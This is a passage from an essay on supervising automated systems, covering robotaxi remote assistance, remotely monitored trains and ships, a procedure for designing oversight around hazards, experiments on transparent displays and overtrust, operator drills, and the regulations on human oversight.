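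Waymo said in a public statement in February that it had about 70 agents on duty and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent (Waymo, 2026). This ratio doesn't measure the actual workload, because some cars are always parked or charging and not every agent can answer every kind of request. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars when San Francisco's supervisors asked for it at a hearing in March. It also declined to say when it would have more capacity.

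All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Most called such details confidential. May Mobility also argued that the numbers could mislead because companies count sessions differently. Motional gave percentages but not totals. Unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 and only about 6 per cent in 2026. If Motional had 100 sessions a day in 2022, about 90 were for obstacles and 10 for other reasons. If the other sessions stayed at 10 a day, obstacle sessions fell to fewer than one a day. If obstacle sessions instead stayed at 90 a day, the total rose to 1,500. Motional says that its cars got better at avoiding obstacles, which makes the first case likelier, but the percentages alone are consistent with both.

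Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks the numbers are kept secret because they would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are", Futurism reports. Waymo answers that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' abilities, since most requests turn out to be unnecessary. It also told California's regulator that only an expert review of each stop can establish whether the car needed the help it got.

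Waymo is probably right that the request rate is a poor measure of how well a car drives, since a car that asks too often may be safer than one that asks too rarely. But a city still needs the request rate, the time each request takes and the number of staff to judge whether the next power cut will block its streets. Even an unnecessary request takes up an agent's time if the agent gets to it before the car has resolved it.

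Companies can change their minds about what to keep confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a regulator's conference on 9 January at which Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled. Waymo later chose to publish the figures, 829 cars and 1,593 stops, but still treats the details of each stop as confidential. SFMTA wants the duration and location of every stop so that the city can plan for an earthquake.

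Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may be delayed and what companies must report. A limit on signal delay would not have helped the ambulance in San Francisco, but a requirement to report how long cars wait for help might have revealed the problem in June.

### Trains and ships that someone watches

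The Dutch railways have tried a different arrangement, in which a remote driver watches one train all the time. *Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs between Hengelo and Enschede, of the kind used to move empty trains to and from their sidings. The train drove itself at GoA2, at up to 125 km/h. Its driver sat in an office in Utrecht, 116 kilometres away, with video from the train and a copy of its controls. If the control link failed, the train would brake fully.

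On one run, the automation did not begin to brake as the train approached a red signal, so the remote driver braked. The automation had sent no request for help, so a remote assistant who waits for requests would not have been watching and might have learned of the problem only after the train had passed the signal.

The drivers had more trouble with a task that depended on the automation's timing. A camera on the train read the signals beside the track, and the driver had to correct any mistakes with a keypad. But the system usually identified a signal reliably only when the train was 30 to 40 metres away, which at 125 km/h leaves about one second. That was generally too little time for the driver to look at the signal, compare it with the reading, and enter the right colour and number and whether each was flashing. Braakman and colleagues suggest better sensors or a speed of 80 to 100 km/h.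 Better sensors look more promising, since even at 80 km/h the driver would have less than two seconds.

Only two remote drivers took part in the trial, both already familiar with the system, and all the runs were in daylight and good weather with a safety driver on board. Both felt safe, although one admitted to getting distracted more easily when the automation was driving. They were hesitant about supervising a train that runs close to its speed limit, because the remote link leaves them less time to step in.

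A person who watches one train continuously leaves no neglect time, so the fan-out formula gives a fan-out of 1. The Dutch arrangement may still save money, for instance because nobody has to travel to a siding to move a train. But one person can't cover 40 trains this way, because the driver has to keep watching a single train, which is also how the driver caught the missed red signal.

Ships, too, must keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times under the international collision regulations, which were written on the assumption that the lookout would be on board. In 2022 a working group of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, agreed that an autonomous or remotely operated ship must still have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene. The organisation planned to adopt a voluntary code for such ships in May 2026 and to have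 a mandatory one in force in January 2032. Until then much depends on national rules. Britain's code for small workboats, for example, has covered remotely operated vessels without a crew since December 2023.

A cargo ship in open water may need no decision for an hour, so by the formula one master ashore could supervise many ships. Whether a regulator should allow that depends on who keeps the lookout. If cameras and radar keep it and alert the master when they detect something, the master is in the same position as Waymo's agents and won't hear about a fishing boat that the sensors miss.

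## Designing oversight that sees more than outcomes

The master ashore would be more likely to hear about the fishing boat if a coastal radar covered the same water independently of the ship's own sensors. Whether the radar is worth its cost depends on how often those sensors miss boats, how much time the radar's warning would leave and what the master could do in that time. A designer can answer these questions only for a particular hazard, so hazards are a better starting point than a level of automation or a number of ships per master.

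### A procedure that starts from hazards

Much of the evidence in earlier sections fits into a procedure with six steps:

1. List the hazards, including faults in the automation and its sensors, and lapses by the supervisor.
2. Set a time budget for each hazard.
3. Assign detection, judgement and action to people or machines that can finish within that time.
4. State what evidence each of them needs and where it will come from.
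5. Name the fallback, which is what happens if nobody responds.
6. Insert failures to find out whether the arrangement works.

A list of hazards based only on past breakdowns will be incomplete, because automation can cause trouble even when every part works. One automatic system may counteract another, or keep working toward its target in conditions its designers never considered.

The time available to decide depends on the evidence, so a designer will probably have to go back and forth between these steps. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 65 miles an hour, or 29 metres a second, towards a lane that a road crew has closed with cones. Its sensors can recognise the cones from 150 metres. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 105 metres to stop, which leaves 45 metres, or about a second and a half, to decide. A remote assistant who takes a few seconds to answer is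 too slow. But if the road authority sends the car a notice of the closure 2 kilometres ahead, there are about 65 seconds to decide, so the car can take an earlier exit or ask a person who has time to reply.

Rasmussen and Goodstein count the designer as a third party to these decisions, alongside the operator and the automation. If an emergency is too fast or too serious for an operator to handle, the designer decides in advance what should happen and automates it. The operator then keeps the plant running within the limits of that protection, and the designer and operator don't need to know much about each other's decisions. But designers are seldom completely confident in their protection, so they also tell operators to check that it works and to step in if it doesn't. To do this, operators need to know the reasons behind the design.

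For example, the tank's second controller shuts off the ingredients at 90 °C. If engineers chose that limit because the lining wears faster above it, an operator who has almost got the backup pump running might reasonably delay the shutdown for two minutes. But if they chose it because the reaction runs out of control at 92 °C, she must not delay it. The temperature display is the same in both cases. Rasmussen and Goodstein found that such reasons seldom reach operators, and that a plant's owner may have to search the minutes of old project meetings to find them.

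The fallback should not wait for a diagnosis. Rasmussen and Goodstein put the search for the root cause last in an emergency, after deciding whether to move the plant to a safer state and whether other equipment can do the job. The fallback also has to be safe when many machines use it at once. Stopping to ask for help was reasonable for one Waymo car at a dark traffic light, but not for hundreds of them in the same evening.

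### Two systems side by side

The table applies the procedure to the tank and the robotaxi. The robotaxi column is an illustrative design and doesn't describe any company's cars.

| | Cooling loop that loses cooling | Robotaxi approaching closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | About 17 hours for a fouling valve; ten minutes for a failed pump | About 65 seconds from a closure notice; 1.5 seconds from the sight of the cones |
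| Who detects | A computer that compares flow with valve opening | The car's sensors and, separately, the road authority's notices |
| Who judges | The operator for fouling; a fixed rule for a failed pump | The car; a remote assistant only if the notice comes early |
| Who acts | The operator arranges cleaning; the computer starts the backup pump | The car slows down, changes lanes or takes an earlier exit |
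| What people watch besides the outcome | Valve opening, flow and a second thermometer | Conflicts between sensors and notices, entries into closed lanes, and how long requests wait |
| If nobody responds | The second controller shuts off the ingredients at 90 °C | The car stops before the cones, out of traffic if it can |

Process evidence matters more for the robotaxi than for the tank. If the tank's operator misses every sign of fouling, the temperature will eventually rise and give her another chance to catch it. A car that drives through closed lanes produces no such signal, because the outcome stays perfect until the car hits someone. Stopping is also a weaker fallback for the car, since a stationary car on a fast road is itself a hazard.

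One advantage a fleet has over a single tank is that the company can use one car's mistake to warn the others. If a car reports cones where its map shows an open lane, the company can direct other cars away from the closure within minutes. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction zone. If they arrived far enough apart, such a warning might have helped the later ones.

### What to add, and what each addition reveals

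| Addition | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Display of control effort and margin | A valve that fouls while the temperature stays at 80 °C | A thermometer that reads low |
| Independent sensor | A thermometer that reads low | An error that both sensors share |
| Comparison of command with result | A valve that sticks | A wrong command that the valve obeys |
| Display of the machine's intent | A wrong target or plan, before the machine acts on it | A mistake that the supervisor shares or doesn't check |
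| Precursor reports | Growing danger, long before the accident record shows it | Kinds of event that nobody counts |
| Planned tests | A seized backup pump, or an operator who overlooks alarms | Failures that nobody thought to test |

A margin display is most useful if it shows how much time is left. In the fouling example, extrapolating the valve's opening overestimated this time. A computer can instead divide the flow by the opening to work out how much the valve could pass when fully open. A valve that passes 50 units a minute at 75 per cent open could pass about 67 units a minute. If that capacity is falling by 1 unit a minute every hour, then in about 17 hours it will reach the 50 units a minute that the tank needs, which is the correct time.

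Displaying the machine's intent can also give a supervisor more time. Suppose a train is travelling at 125 km/h. It needs 861 metres to stop at its normal braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, and 502 metres at its emergency rate of 1.2. If normal braking doesn't start on time, a driver who knows where it should start still has 359 metres, or about ten seconds, to apply the emergency brakes.

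Operators can compare a command with its result only if the display shows the two separately. *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces* (2005) argues that designers should distinguish between the person, the automation and the plant, and that the displays in some nuclear plants failed to do so. The lamp at Three Mile Island is an example.

It also helps to require positive evidence that all is well instead of relying on the absence of an alarm. In a 2022 draft of its principles for unattended trains, Britain's Office of Rail and Road says that a train must not move until its systems confirm that it is safe. Under this rule, a failed sensor keeps the train at the platform. Unless trains run around the clock, the draft also requires an empty train to travel the whole line before each day's service to check that nothing is in the way.

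### Experiments with displays that show the machine's workings

Researchers call a display "transparent" when it reveals what automation is doing, but engineers also use the word for automation that its operator doesn't notice. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call the first "seeing into" a machine and the second "seeing through" it, as when a remote-controlled arm works so well that its operator forgets about it. They cite emails between developers and the regulator as evidence that MCAS, the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was designed to be invisible to pilots. A specification that requires only "transparent automation" could therefore lead to either kind.

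*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most realistic tests of showing operators what automation is doing. Its three experiments used licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Two of them dealt with the automation of single components, such as controllers and protection devices. The new displays showed automatic activity next to each component and gave more detail on separate screens. In one experiment, the crews also received messages explaining which equipment had failed and why.

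In the third experiment, which appears to be the 2009 study mentioned earlier, a program carried out whole procedures during a cold start of the plant. The crews received two extra displays showing which step the program had reached, what it had done and what it would do next.

A review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes the results in more detail:

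| | Displays for single components | Displays for the procedure program |
|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Awareness of the situation | Better in one experiment of two | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |

One possible reason for the difference is where the information appeared. When a display shows what a controller is doing next to the valve it controls, the operator hardly has to look anywhere else, whereas reading a separate screen about the program's progress means not looking at the plant. But the kind of automation also differed, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations. Skraaning and Jamieson caution against assuming that what worked for components will work for automation that runs whole procedures.

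This is fairly good evidence for showing the valve's opening beside the tank's temperature, but weaker evidence for a screen on which a computer explains its plan for the whole batch.

### Does more information overload people?

All these additions could give a supervisor too much to take in. Sheridan and Hennessy advised against giving a supervisor more than a decision needs, and the alarm flood at Milford Haven supports that advice. The experiments give less reason to worry. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 of them, and only two found that transparency increased workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, which the researchers put down to having more text to read.

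These results are probably weak evidence about emergencies. Twelve of the 17 studies used people with no expertise in the job, often students, and the smallest study had only 10 participants. Nine concerned military tasks, such as supervising drones. Eight used the same model, which adds information at three levels: what the machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe thought it was too early to call this model validated, partly because different researchers had put different information at the same level.

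One extra number beside one temperature is no burden, but an operator with 600 control loops would get 600 extra numbers. A list of the five loops with the least margin would give her most of the benefit, and the computer that calculates the margins can also sort them.

### Does it earn trust it doesn't deserve?

The concern about trust has better support. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A computer recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the missions, the students saw only how much weight the computer gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, they also saw its calculations, including the conditions it had taken into account, such as rain.

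| | Basic display | Calculations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that students accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice that students rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

When the students could see the calculations, they made about four more correct choices in every 100 missions, almost all because they accepted good advice more often. They still followed about 7 of the 25 wrong recommendations in each 100 missions, although the screen showed evidence of the errors. For instance, if the computer had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the calculation.

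So the students trusted the computer more, although it was no more reliable. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, but it might elsewhere. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and others in which transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. They also cite one by Gegoff and others in which transparency helped people reject wrong advice from an aid they knew to be less reliable, but not from a more reliable one. That is discouraging for control rooms, because nobody would install an aid there that was wrong a quarter of the time.

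In Tatasciore's study, accurate confidence ratings shifted the students' attention between recommendations without improving their choices overall. About half of the students saw whether the computer was 90 or 60 per cent confident in each recommendation. They rejected 74 per cent of its wrong advice when it was less confident, but only 64 per cent when it was more confident. *Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports no benefit from case-by-case confidence ratings, but a substantial one from explaining simple features of the computer's method beforehand. Letting people choose how much they see doesn't seem to help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that it made people no more accurate than a fixed display did.

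Showing a machine's reasoning seems to help people use good automation more than it helps them catch bad automation. To catch errors, a designer should rely more on evidence that doesn't come from the machine, and have a computer, not the operator, look for conflicts. An independent program could have compared the map with the calculation and alerted the students that the map showed rain and the calculation included none, though they would still have had to decide what to do about it.

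### Testing the supervisor

A designer can't assume that a person will notice what a new display shows. In a drill, an engineer could show the operator a false reading for the valve opening, let it rise slowly past 75 per cent, and record when she notices, what she thinks is wrong and what she does. The real loop would run as usual, and any real alarm would end the drill. Airport security similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags.

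It takes many drills to show that an operator is reliable. By the same calculation as for accident-free miles, she has to catch 29 faults in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that she misses fewer than 10 per cent of faults. At one drill a month, this takes almost two and a half years. Ten operators could complete 29 drills between them in three months, but the result would describe the group, and one of them might be much worse than the rest.

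Drills also improve the performance they measure, because people who expect faults look harder for them. A company that tests its operators for three months and then stops should expect them to do worse afterwards. If it continues the drills, the improvement is real and is a reason to run them. An early wrong diagnosis had a similar effect on Manzey's students, making them more careful.

The tests should include wrong advice and failed sensors as well as broken valves and pumps. They should also cover the fallback. For example, a robotaxi company should test what happens to the queue when several hundred cars send help requests within an hour, which it can do in simulation.

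### What the law requires

Rules differ in whether they ask how a system reaches its results or only how good the results are. Five of them bear on the cases in earlier sections:

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Process: people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system |
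| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Process: a supervisor must see what a self-driving machine is doing |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since May 2024; the government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027 | Mainly outcomes: as safe as careful and competent drivers |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | A working party approved the text in January 2026; no effect before 2027 | Both: a safety case and audits, then reports from the road |
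| NUREG-0711 | US nuclear regulator's guidance; third revision from 2012 | Process: reasons for each allocation, and simulator tests with crews |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those that sift job applications or help to run an electricity supply. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

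Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to either system in the two-column table above. The tank's controller follows a rule that engineers wrote in full, so it doesn't count as AI under the Act. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, although future EU vehicle rules must take Article 14 into account.

The Machinery Regulation is more specific. It covers machines such as driverless warehouse trucks and farm robots, but not ordinary road vehicles. A self-driving machine must give its supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and movements, and must warn of present or developing dangers. It must not run when this supervisory function is off. But the function can be on while the supervisor is looking at a phone, as the operator in Tempe was.

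The UK Act takes almost the opposite approach. It defines a car as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings so that they can step in immediately. The main safeguards are therefore vehicle approval, a licensed operator for cars without a responsible person on board, and the government's duty to monitor how the cars perform. The Act also lets regulators demand information from companies, so it doesn't rely on the accident record alone. The UN regulation similarly aims for the safety of a competent and careful driver, but requires more evidence before approval. It goes beyond the lane-keeping systems covered by Regulation 157 and would apply to robotaxis.

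NUREG-0711 comes closest to the six-step procedure. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use it to review how a plant's designers divided the work between people and automation. The designers have to explain each allocation, work out what information every task needs, and then put trained crews through simulated events, including failures of instruments and automation. This takes a lot of time and money, so it suits a reactor that will run for decades better than a car whose software changes every few weeks.

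### Checking the rules against a 2026 framework

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for checking whether such rules would produce effective oversight. It came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. For monitoring, they ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether overseers are able to act, including whether they have the authority and skill, and whether circumstances allow an action that would help.

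Most of the rules are strongest on giving people information and authority. Article 14 requires an interface from which people can detect anomalies, and the Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It is harder to guarantee that those people will notice a problem. Article 14 calls for them to remain aware of automation bias, but many of Manzey's students showed that bias despite a warning. Of the five rules, NUREG-0711 calls most directly for tests of whether the people who will do the job notice and understand a failure in time.

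Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, developers or managers review many cases together and change the system. A compliance layer enforces laws and contracts. Under the UK Act, people do little real-time oversight of a robotaxi except when it asks for help, so more depends on the other layers. Those layers can make up the difference only if the company collects and shares evidence, such as records of cars entering closed lanes. A limit on how long cars may wait for an answer would not fit neatly into one layer, because the wait is a real-time problem that only managers can fix.

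The framework includes a template in which an organisation records who monitors what, how often, and what they can do about it. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. That is useful to know before an accident, but the exercise doesn't show that organisations which use the template have fewer accidents.

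The framework defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is the right aim, but it is an outcome, and accident records would reveal it only slowly. An organisation could get a provisional answer within months by inserting failures and measuring what share of them overseers catch, and how quickly, though only for the kinds of failure it had thought to insert.
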